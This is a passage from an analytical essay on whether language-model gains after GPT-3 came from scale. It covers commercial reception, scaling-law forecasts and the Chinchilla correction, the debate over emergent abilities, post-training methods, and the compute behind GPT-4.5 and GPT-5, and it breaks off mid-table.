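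OpenAI also told customers that they could improve results by training the model on their own examples or on human feedback. The paper had recommended something similar to the second method to address the limits of pure prediction, so OpenAI was not planning to rely on size alone.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the API would be free for the first two months and open only to qualified customers. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using it and it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI figures cited in the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*.

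That is roughly 6 billion tokens a day, so in seven weeks the API generated as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one, because training also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the largest model produced all the text, generating it would have used as much compute as the training run within about five months. Smaller models produced some of it, which lengthens this estimate, but processing customers' prompts also takes compute, which shortens it. Either way, someone who judged GPT-3 by its training bill was leaving out a cost of similar size, along with the income that was supposed to cover both.

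In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much," according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. He said the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes, but he also wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". He had a commercial interest in both lowering expectations of GPT-3 and raising them for its successors. His remarks are good evidence that OpenAI knew about GPT-3's faults, but they tell us almost nothing about whether a larger model would remove them.

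### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 exclusively. OpenAI (2020) added that it had received tens of thousands of applications to use its API and that nothing would change for the API's users. Microsoft could therefore build GPT-3 itself into its products, while other companies had to keep sending their text to OpenAI.

Microsoft described AI as a platform for other people to build on, like the personal computer or the internet. It called GPT-3's commercial and creative potential "profound" and said that nobody had yet imagined most of its uses. It did not discuss scaling laws or whether a model ten times larger would be better, the question that divided Gwern and nostalgebraist. Microsoft could have wanted GPT-3 as a product without having a view on that question.

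Microsoft made most of its commitment to OpenAI before it licensed GPT-3. It had invested $1 billion in the company about a year earlier, as ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020) noted. In May 2020 it had announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI's models, and GPT-3 was trained on it. The $1 billion was over 200 times the $4.6 million that Li had estimated for one training run, which was equivalent to 355 years on a single graphics chip at about $1.50 an hour. Microsoft also sells computing through its Azure service, so it stood to gain from very large models even if another company's product became the popular one.

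### Developers: the trend and the present level

Leo Gao, one of the earliest enthusiasts among developers, published a summary, *Why GPT-3 Matters*, the day after the paper came out. He wrote that performance still rose smoothly at GPT-3's size "instead of plateauing", which implied that still larger models would do better. This impressed him partly because in late 2019 he had wrongly expected the race for bigger models to pause while researchers looked for better ways of generating text from existing ones.

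Gao acknowledged that GPT-3 did significantly worse than fine-tuned models on most tests, but he thought it mattered because it did reasonably well at tasks its developers had not anticipated, with no further training. He saw "no signs of stopping", but his evidence covered only one more order of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues had acknowledged that the loss curve might be bending slightly. He also argued that once something is possible, it is only a matter of time before it is practical. This is a prediction about costs, since something can be possible but too expensive to do often.

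Max Woolf, who had built popular tools for working with GPT-2, was more cautious after trying the GPT-3 API. On 18 July Willison (2020), a software developer, linked to Woolf's essay, *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, and quoted its main figures. Woolf had generated humorous tweets with both models and judged 30 to 40 per cent of GPT-3's usable, against 5 to 10 per cent of GPT-2's. He called this a massive improvement, but said the remaining failure rate of 60 to 70 per cent was "patently unsuitable for a production application".

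How bad this is depends on whether a person checks the output. At the middle of each range, someone who reads five tweets from GPT-3 has an 88 per cent chance of finding a usable one, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-2. A program that posts GPT-3's tweets unchecked would post about two bad ones for every good one. Brown and colleagues had made a similar point about disinformation, that a bot which wrote coherently 99 per cent of the time would still need a person to filter out the rest. Woolf's figures are one person's judgement of one kind of joke, so they are weak evidence of how much GPT-3 improved on other tasks. They do explain why he and Gao disagreed about the model's importance, since Gao was looking at the trend and Woolf at what he could release that summer.

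The harshest reading from this group appeared in *The case against the import of GPT-3*, a writer's comments published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in July 2020. The writer called training such a large system "a towering achievement" but a dead end on the way to general AI. GPT-3's architecture was three years old, and OpenAI had only greatly increased its width, number of layers and number of attention heads (parallel copies of the step that compares tokens). The writer took this as a sign that the field had run out of ideas.

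OpenAI's researchers were worried about the limits of training a model to predict the next token, and expected the same limits for other architectures trained in a similar way. They proposed adding to the method, and did not say that a larger network would be impossible to train. The writer also claimed they had said they were close to fundamental limits in training an architecture like this, so that GPT-3 was an end-point, which overstates what they wrote.

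### Investors: what GPT-3 might save

Venture capital firms joined the discussion of GPT-3 at the end of July. They buy shares in young companies, so they gain if those companies become cheaper to build, and their public comments also advertise them to founders. Their comments show what investors found exciting, but are poor evidence about the technology.

*Some Thoughts on GPT-3*, published on 27 July by the New York firm Union Square Ventures, dismissed the objection that GPT-3 doesn't understand its sentences, arguing that "understanding" is as badly defined as "intelligence". It treated where people could use the model in place of human labour as the more useful question. A customer support worker who checked GPT-3's drafts might handle many more requests, and a programmer might hand over the tedious work of building user interfaces. It did not discuss whether a larger model would do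 better. The author noted that a falling need for human labour was one of the premises of his book, *World After Capital*.

Two days later Andreessen Horowitz, a larger firm in California, released a podcast in which Frank Chen, one of its AI specialists, answered a colleague's questions. Chen and Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, gave the clearest account of how an investor might estimate the savings from GPT-3. Chen imagined a start-up that raises $10 million and spends half of it on collecting data, hiring machine learning staff and renting chips. He hoped that a future version of GPT-3 would cut that $5 million to $100,000, because the start-up would only have to show the model some examples.

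Chen estimated that training GPT-3 once cost $5 million to $10 million. By his figures, the savings of two start-ups would equal the higher estimate. Many researchers thought the training was a waste of money because they compared its cost with a gain of a few points on a benchmark, but an investor could think it cheap compared with the payrolls of every company that might rent the model.

But the start-ups would not necessarily keep the savings. Sonal Chokshi, the host, suggested that an API open to everyone could start a race to the bottom, since each company would have to find some other way to stand out. Chen expected Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu and Tencent to offer competing services, which would push prices down further. Neither could say who would end up with the money. Chen said several times that it was too early to tell whether anyone could build a good product on GPT-3.

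He was just as careful about scaling. He found it "crazy" that a model trained on text could do two-digit arithmetic, and wondered whether this might be the start of a path to general intelligence. But he also said there is a limit to how big these models can get, without giving a size or a reason.

### Did Google and DeepMind believe in scaling?

Google had the money and chips to train a model like GPT-3, and its own researchers had invented the transformer, the architecture GPT-3 uses, in 2017. In July 2020 someone asked in a forum discussion why Google had not already trained such a model, and whether it might have done so in secret. Gwern answered that it had not, because Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI did.

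He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculative research. It had just published GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters, but he attributed that to its potential use in Google Translate. GShard is also a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each token, so its size is not comparable with GPT-3's. He thought DeepMind expected to build general AI by copying the brain's functions one module at a time. In his view, it would devote a lot of compute to a proven method, as it had with its game-playing programs, but would not risk the company on one.

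OpenAI lacked DeepMind's secure funding and large staff, so it could not win by DeepMind's methods. Successful scaling would attract money for more scaling, and if scaling failed, OpenAI would have trailed its rivals anyway.

This last point weakens Gwern's diagnosis. If he is right about the incentives, OpenAI and DeepMind could have given scaling the same odds and still spent differently, because OpenAI had less to lose. Their spending in 2020 is therefore poor evidence of what they believed. Gwern also named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei as the believers at OpenAI, and both co-wrote the paper that forecasts limits to pure prediction. The two positions are compatible because the bet Gwern described went beyond making GPT-3 bigger and included reinforcement learning on top of large networks.

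The laboratories' publications over the next two years show that the difference did not last. Google presented a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and in April 2022 it presented PaLM, which uses all of its 540 billion parameters on every token. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, a few months after Gwern's comment, but did not publish it until December 2021. Outsiders could not have known about that training run at the time, which is a reason to distrust any account of a company's beliefs that relies on its publications.

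Gwern, judging from outside, was probably right about the laboratories' priorities in the summer of 2020, but he overestimated how firmly they held to them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Chen was already describing Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 in July as part of "a bit of an arms race".

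Facebook moved in the same direction despite the doubts of LeCun and other leaders. In the summer of 2020, Jerome Pesenti, its head of AI, criticized a tweet generator that ran on GPT-3 after it wrote antisemitic messages for him, Synced (2020) reported. In May 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, released OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. A company that doubts a method will lead to general intelligence may still need its own large model to study, or to avoid depending on a competitor's.

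Groups that wanted to follow OpenAI needed several specialized teams as well as money. Several participants in a workshop on GPT-3, described in the report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), expected the gains to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. One of them compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, because it takes separate teams to run the training, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and look for problems such as bias. A university group that agreed with Gwern's essay could still lack the staff to act on it.

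### Ideas and computers

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was running Tesla's AI work when the GPT-3 paper came out, described its effect on him in a 2024 recollection quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. Around 2011, he wrote, the field was short of ideas, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3, he wrote, showed that simply training a bigger model improved results on many practical tasks. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". Given such a computer today, he would know exactly what to do with it, and would then ask for more.

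Karpathy wrote this four years later, when he knew how the bet had turned out, so it is weaker evidence of what people thought in 2020 than anything written at the time. He also said the change held for the time being and "possibly not forever". Brown and colleagues had expected in 2020 that a different approach would probably have to supplement prediction, which is consistent with Karpathy's claim if scaling was enough for the next few models but not for all of them. A company deciding in 2020 whether to hire researchers or buy chips mainly needed to know whether ideas or compute would limit those next few models.

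## Whether the gains continued after GPT-3

Karpathy's account assumes that models kept improving as they grew. In 2020 that was still a forecast, which required loss to keep falling as developers added compute and lower loss to keep bringing useful abilities. Two essays from that year tried to test the forecast by extrapolating the curves in GPT-3's results.

### Two forecasts from GPT-3's scores

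*Predictions for GPT-N* sorts 63 benchmarks, mostly by eye, according to how their scores changed with the number of parameters. About half seemed to be levelling off, including the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, the physical common-sense test PIQA, LAMBADA, and the school reading exams in RACE. The other half, including TriviaQA, BoolQ and arithmetic, still seemed to be rising. The essay says a much larger model would "probably" not become an all-purpose question-answerer, but warns that eight models spanning three orders of magnitude are a weak basis for a forecast. A commenter added that scores capped at 100 per cent must eventually flatten, and that GPT-3 was already close to the cap or to human scores on several of these tests.

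A more serious flaw in plotting scores against size is that all eight models trained on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so the curves look flatter than they would if every model had trained on a suitable amount. Lukas Finnveden avoided this problem in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) by plotting scores against loss, then using the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute each level of loss would take.

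Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 equally weighted categories and rescaled the scores so that zero meant guessing and one meant his estimate of the best possible result. OpenAI's graph of average scores bends sharply upward at the largest model, partly because it includes ten arithmetic benchmarks. Most of the bend disappeared when Finnveden counted arithmetic as a single category. On this measure, GPT-3 stayed on the trend set by the smaller models.

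He then extended the trend, which suggested that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought a ten-thousandfold increase might be. He considered success more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 to a million times, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and for cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years, he cut this cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He didn't equate near-perfect scores with human-level intelligence. He expected such a model to automate many routine language tasks, but probably not most human work.

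The first good test came in April 2022 with Google's PaLM, which was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added its scores to his graph. SuperGLUE was above the trend, common-sense and reading tasks were on it, and question answering and sentence completion were below. The average fell almost exactly on the line. But two years had passed and Google claimed improvements in method, so he thought PaLM was somewhat below the trend for scale alone. Google had not reported PaLM's loss on comparable text, so Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and training data. The result therefore tests the whole prediction from compute to scores, but it can't show whether each step was right.

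In May 2023 he added Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Average performance was again about on trend, though he had GPT-4 scores for only four of his more than 20 benchmarks.

### Too little text

By then the formulas behind the forecast had changed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one group of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of different sizes at each level, with smaller models trained on more text. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size and higher for models that were smaller or larger.

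The best model size and the best amount of training text each grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the corrected rule as about 20 tokens of training text for every parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

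The earlier advice was wrong mainly because of how Kaplan and colleagues handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the model reaches its best loss near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss at points along the way. A model measured partway hadn't yet trained at the lower learning rates, so short runs looked worse than they needed to. This made even small compute budgets seem to need a lot of text. The recommended amount of text then seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose, which left most of the extra compute for larger models. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the relationship between compute and the best model size that doesn't show up in models that small.

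Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the two shortages:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the part of the text that no model could predict. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little text. The table applies the formula to GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, two imaginary models that follow the new rule, and Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test that rule.

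| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Imaginary, same compute as GPT-3 | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
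| Imaginary, same loss as GPT-3 | 32 billion | 640 billion | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so enlarging the model could reduce only the remaining fifth. Gopher used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3 and barely improved on it. A model with less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters could have matched its loss with 40 per cent of the compute.

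The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The constants are specific to DeepMind's text and tokens, so only the differences between rows apply to GPT-3. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to repeat the fit from partly reconstructed data, also challenged the published confidence intervals as suspiciously narrow. For the exponent that links model size to compute, DeepMind's interval from this formula runs from 0.454 to 0.455, while its other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. All three methods still imply that models like GPT-3 were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

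The experiments behind the rule used at most about 1 per cent of GPT-3's compute, so Chinchilla was an important test of it at a larger scale. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it predicted every part of a large collection of test texts better than Gopher did. On a set of Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a loss about 4 per cent lower. DeepMind had also made a few smaller changes, including a different method of updating the parameters. The rule still rests on only two comparable runs at large scale.

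### What the formula implies about returns

Because the formula has a floor, the gain from more compute depends on whether one measures total loss or only the avoidable part above the floor. If one starts from GPT-3's compute and follows the new rule, each of the next two tenfold increases cuts the avoidable loss by about 29 per cent. Total loss falls by 4 per cent and then by 3, because the floor stays at 1.69. Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no floor, expected total loss to fall by 11 per cent each time.

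Finnveden was surprised that the floor was so high, since Gwern had put human performance at about 0.7, but Gwern's figure is in bits per character and the floor of 1.69 is in nats per token. At roughly 4.3 characters per token, the floor is about 0.57 bits per character, slightly better than Gwern's figure for people. If both numbers were right, a model could beat people at prediction before reaching the floor. The floor is extrapolated from a curve, though, and no experiment has come close enough to measure it.

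### Scores on the old tests and a new one

The results for Chinchilla and Gopher can also be used to check the forecasts in *Predictions for GPT-N*. The table shows the percentages of correct answers that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The TriviaQA prompts included 64 examples, the RACE prompts included several, and the others included none.

| Test | Trend forecast in 2020 | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
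|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Flattening | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Flattening | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| LAMBADA | Flattening | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| RACE (high school) | Flattening | 46.8 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| WinoGrande | Unclear | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | Rising | 71.2 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| BoolQ | Rising | 60.5 | 79.3 | 83.7 |

Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA hardly moved, as forecast, although doubling the compute is too small a step to prove a plateau. The forecast was badly wrong on RACE. DeepMind's prompts for RACE differed from OpenAI's, so GPT-3's score isn't comparable, but Gopher and Chinchilla used the same format and the same compute, and Chinchilla scored almost 11 points higher. Some of the flatness nostalgebraist saw in reading comprehension was therefore not a limit of transformers. BoolQ scores rose, as forecast, but TriviaQA scores barely rose.

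MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, came out after GPT-3 and left more room for improvement. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent, and human experts averaged 89.8. GPT-3 scored 43.9, Gopher 60.0 and Chinchilla 67.6. In 2021 a group of 73 competitive forecasters expected the best score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 a year later. Chinchilla passed both in March 2022. The rise from GPT-3 to Gopher was more than twice the rise from Gopher to Chinchilla, although by the formula Gopher's loss is hardly lower than GPT-3's. DeepMind assembled its own training text, and its choice of text probably explains part of Gopher's gain.

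### Which side the correction helped

People who expected more ability per dollar were right. Developers had wasted much of their compute, so the 2020 curves understated what a given budget could buy. The supply of text also lasted longer than nostalgebraist had expected. Chinchilla trained on more than three times the 410 billion tokens he had assumed were all of Common Crawl.

Nostalgebraist was right, though, that text, not model size, would become the main constraint. Under the new rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and 400 times GPT-3's compute. That compute would cost about $2 billion at the price Gwern used, at least 20 times what he had expected. A model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should put more effort into collecting data, and suspected that larger datasets would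 help only if their quality stayed high.

The correction made human-level AI look closer under one forecasting method and further away under another. In the comments on Finnveden's post on PaLM, readers worked through both. Finnveden's own method estimates how much compute a model needs to reach a given score, and the correction moves its forecast earlier. One model in Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines assumes that an AI would need as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, and estimates the compute needed to train a network of that size. Under the new rule, a network that large needs much more text, so when Finnveden put the rule into his copy of her model, the median compute rose by a factor of about 300.

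Cotra's method is less reliable here because it counts parameters, which became an increasingly poor guide to what a model could do after 2022. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained only on publicly available data, outperformed GPT-3. In May 2023 Willison (2023) quoted Google's report on PaLM 2, whose largest version was significantly smaller than PaLM but used more training compute and performed much better. Google credited careful data selection and design, and wrote that scaling up models "is not the only way to improve performance".

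Developers have since deliberately gone beyond the 20-token rule. The rule minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for what the model costs to run. A company that expects to answer many millions of prompts saves money by training a smaller model for longer than the rule advises. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's smaller models this way, as using more training compute to make them cheaper to run. These models are smaller than GPT-3, so comparing them by size alone would wrongly suggest that progress had reversed.

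Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, is some evidence that ordinary scaling still worked in 2024. Meta said it followed the familiar approach of applying straightforward methods at ever larger scale, with only minimal changes in design from Llama 2, and judged the result competitive with the best closed models. It also noted that little was publicly known about the size of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3. Outsiders can compare the scores of recent models, but without sizes, token counts and losses they can't tell whether those models fall on, above or below the old scaling curve.

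### How far ahead scores can be predicted

Before most of this information disappeared, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) made a wider test than Finnveden's, using scores from 36 models of 11 designs that covered five orders of magnitude of compute. From each model's size and training data, the researchers calculated how much compute a model with the ideal balance of the two would need to reach the same loss. Then they hid the scores of the strongest models, fitted an S-curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden scores.

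Overall scores on MMLU and on a selection of hard tasks from BIG-Bench were fairly predictable. Predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by six percentage points on average, and the error grew with larger increases. The method worked only if the weaker models had already made some progress, because it is hard to tell from a curve still near zero when it will rise. If the trend continued, the researchers expected models to pass the human score of 80 per cent on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 190 times the compute of GPT-3. They put the chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3, at about 90 per cent.

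Individual tasks were harder to predict. The prediction error was below 10 per cent for more than half of them but far larger for some. GPT-3's results showed a similar pattern, with average performance rising steadily while the ability to add three-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022 and 2023, the main argument about scaling became whether such jumps are real.

### Sudden abilities

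In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that such abilities therefore can't be predicted simply by extending the results of smaller models. They listed 137 of them in an appendix, according to *Emergence* (2025). One of their graphs plots the accuracy of GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA on modular arithmetic against training compute, with each model given two solved examples.

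In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation. They argued that the probability of a model getting each token right improves smoothly, but that many tests turn this smooth improvement into a jump. Tests that give credit only for a perfect answer do this because small errors compound, as janus had argued about long tasks. Tests with few questions have a similar effect at the low end, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero out of 100. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

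*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a hidden score and a pass mark. Suppose a model's hidden score varies from question to question, and its average rises by one standard deviation with every tenfold increase in compute. If the average starts three standard deviations below the pass mark, the pass rate goes from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and then 84 per cent. The average score rises by the same amount each time, but someone who looks only at the pass rate sees almost no progress followed by a sudden jump.

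GPT-3's addition fits this explanation well. Quanta Magazine reported that under the new metrics, larger models got more and more of the digits right, so the ability to add seemed to grow gradually. A forecaster who had scored individual digits might have predicted that larger models would learn to add, since the 13-billion-parameter model may already have been getting nearly half the digits right. Too few questions can't explain this case, because Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems of each type.

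The metric doesn't fully explain those results. The table below shows the per-digit accuracy implied by GPT-3's published addition scores, assuming that each answer has as many digits as the numbers added and that errors are independent.

| Digits in each number | Sums fully right | Implied accuracy per digit | Sums fully right if accuracy per digit had stayed at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 93% | 80% |
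| 4 | 26% | 71% | 74% |
| 5 | 9% | 62% | 69% |

If strict marking alone explained the lower scores on longer sums, GPT-3 would have got about three-quarters of the four-digit sums right. But its accuracy on each digit also fell as the sums got longer, perhaps because of the way OpenAI split numbers into tokens, and changing the metric would not remove that drop.

Other researchers have found jumps that also appear on smoother measures. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers saved copies of models during training and tested them on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three stayed near the level of guessing until the loss dropped below a certain value, and then improved. This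 fits the lesson of Chinchilla because it ties ability to loss rather than to the number of parameters. It is also evidence against the idea that every jump comes from marking answers right or wrong.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail scores and looks for sudden changes in continuous measures, such as the range of words a model uses. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time. But the models were small, and a shift in vocabulary is very different from a new ability such as addition, so this is weak evidence about what happens when developers make large models larger.

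*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees, citing sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during a single training run. It considers it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism.

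Whether abilities improve smoothly or suddenly matters less for predicting the next model than it seems to. A model that gets most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs a correct sum, so the jump in usefulness is real even where the underlying improvement is smooth. Forecasters can see the smooth improvement coming only if they have thought of the task, chosen a measure that shows partial progress, and tested models that have made some. Nostalgebraist noted in *GPT-4 prediction* that GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator between many languages, and that neither it nor the first ChatGPT could read Morse code. He concluded that the order in which abilities appear has little to do with how hard people find them. A forecaster can predict the average score on a benchmark to within a few points and still not know which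 task models will learn next.

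## Whether size alone produced the gains

Alexander's worry depended on OpenAI having improved on GPT-2 simply by making it larger. Developers kept enlarging their models after 2020, but they also chose the training text more carefully, trained the models in other ways after pretraining, and let them run longer on each question. The rise in scores since then supports the 2020 argument only to the extent that size caused the increase.

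### What developers added to prediction

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI's first remedy was to train on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The model then produced several answers to each new prompt, and people ranked them. From the rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

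P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Finally they adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For the largest model, this stage took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The comparison measures which answers people preferred, and much of the gain came from the model attempting the task they had in mind.

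Reinforcement learning on checkable problems replaces the human judge with a program. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and the program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, for an average score of 0.25. In the simplest version, training raises the probability of the tokens in each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 (1 minus the average) and lowers the probability of those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25. No one has to write a correct solution. Most of the compute is used to generate the attempts.

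The third addition is longer reasoning when the model is used. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass through its network for every token, and it can correct a mistake before giving its answer. At first this needed only a different prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Google researchers included worked steps in the examples they gave to PaLM, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing. Reinforcement learning later trained models to reason at length, because attempts that do so succeed more often. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what are now called reasoning models.

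Whether these count as new ideas depends on what the 2020 claim was. All three fall outside the claim that enlarging a next-token predictor would be enough. They are harder to classify if the claim was only that no undiscovered principle stood in the way. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained systems on human preferences in 2017, Brown and colleagues had recommended doing so with language models, and both laboratories had already spent heavily on reinforcement learning for games. Prompting a model to reason at greater length is hardly an invention. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the best candidate for a new idea, since more than four years passed between GPT-3 and the first released model that gained a great deal from it, although the parts were available throughout.

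The additions also depend on size. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, GPT-4 was the model that could use written reasoning productively, and this prompted the work that led to reasoning models. Pachocki regards prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. Pretraining is likewise necessary but not sufficient in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), where it gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

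### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Among later GPT models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came closest to testing the effect of size alone. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and, unlike o1, did not reason at length before answering. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote an OpenAI engineer saying that no single cluster was large enough, so the company had to train across several and change the software it had used for GPT-4. Making the model larger therefore required new engineering, though not a new theory of how machines learn.

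Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares models across time by combining each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only relative to those of other models. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6.

That is a solid gain, and the blogger tmychow argued in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that it was what scaling should produce. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differed mainly in size. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend extrapolated from their results. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of size, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from whatever OpenAI had learned about data and design in the two years after GPT-4.

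GPT-4.5 was still a poor product. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released three days earlier, scored 141.8. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (Transformer, 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an older, smaller Claude model, which he called "a big disaster" for the company.

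GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150, a larger rise over GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had made over GPT-4. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5, about 3,000 times GPT-3's total. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

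Epoch AI explains this with the cost of post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By a rough estimate from limited data, the methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In round numbers, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million and $2 million.

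OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But larger models are slower and more expensive to experiment on, good problems for reinforcement learning take time to collect, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an outside inference, but it fits the prices, dates and scores.

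It also implies that the bargain was temporary. The table continues Epoch AI's round numbers by tripling post-training and leaving pretraining at $20 million.

| Post-training | Total | Increase in total cost from the row above |
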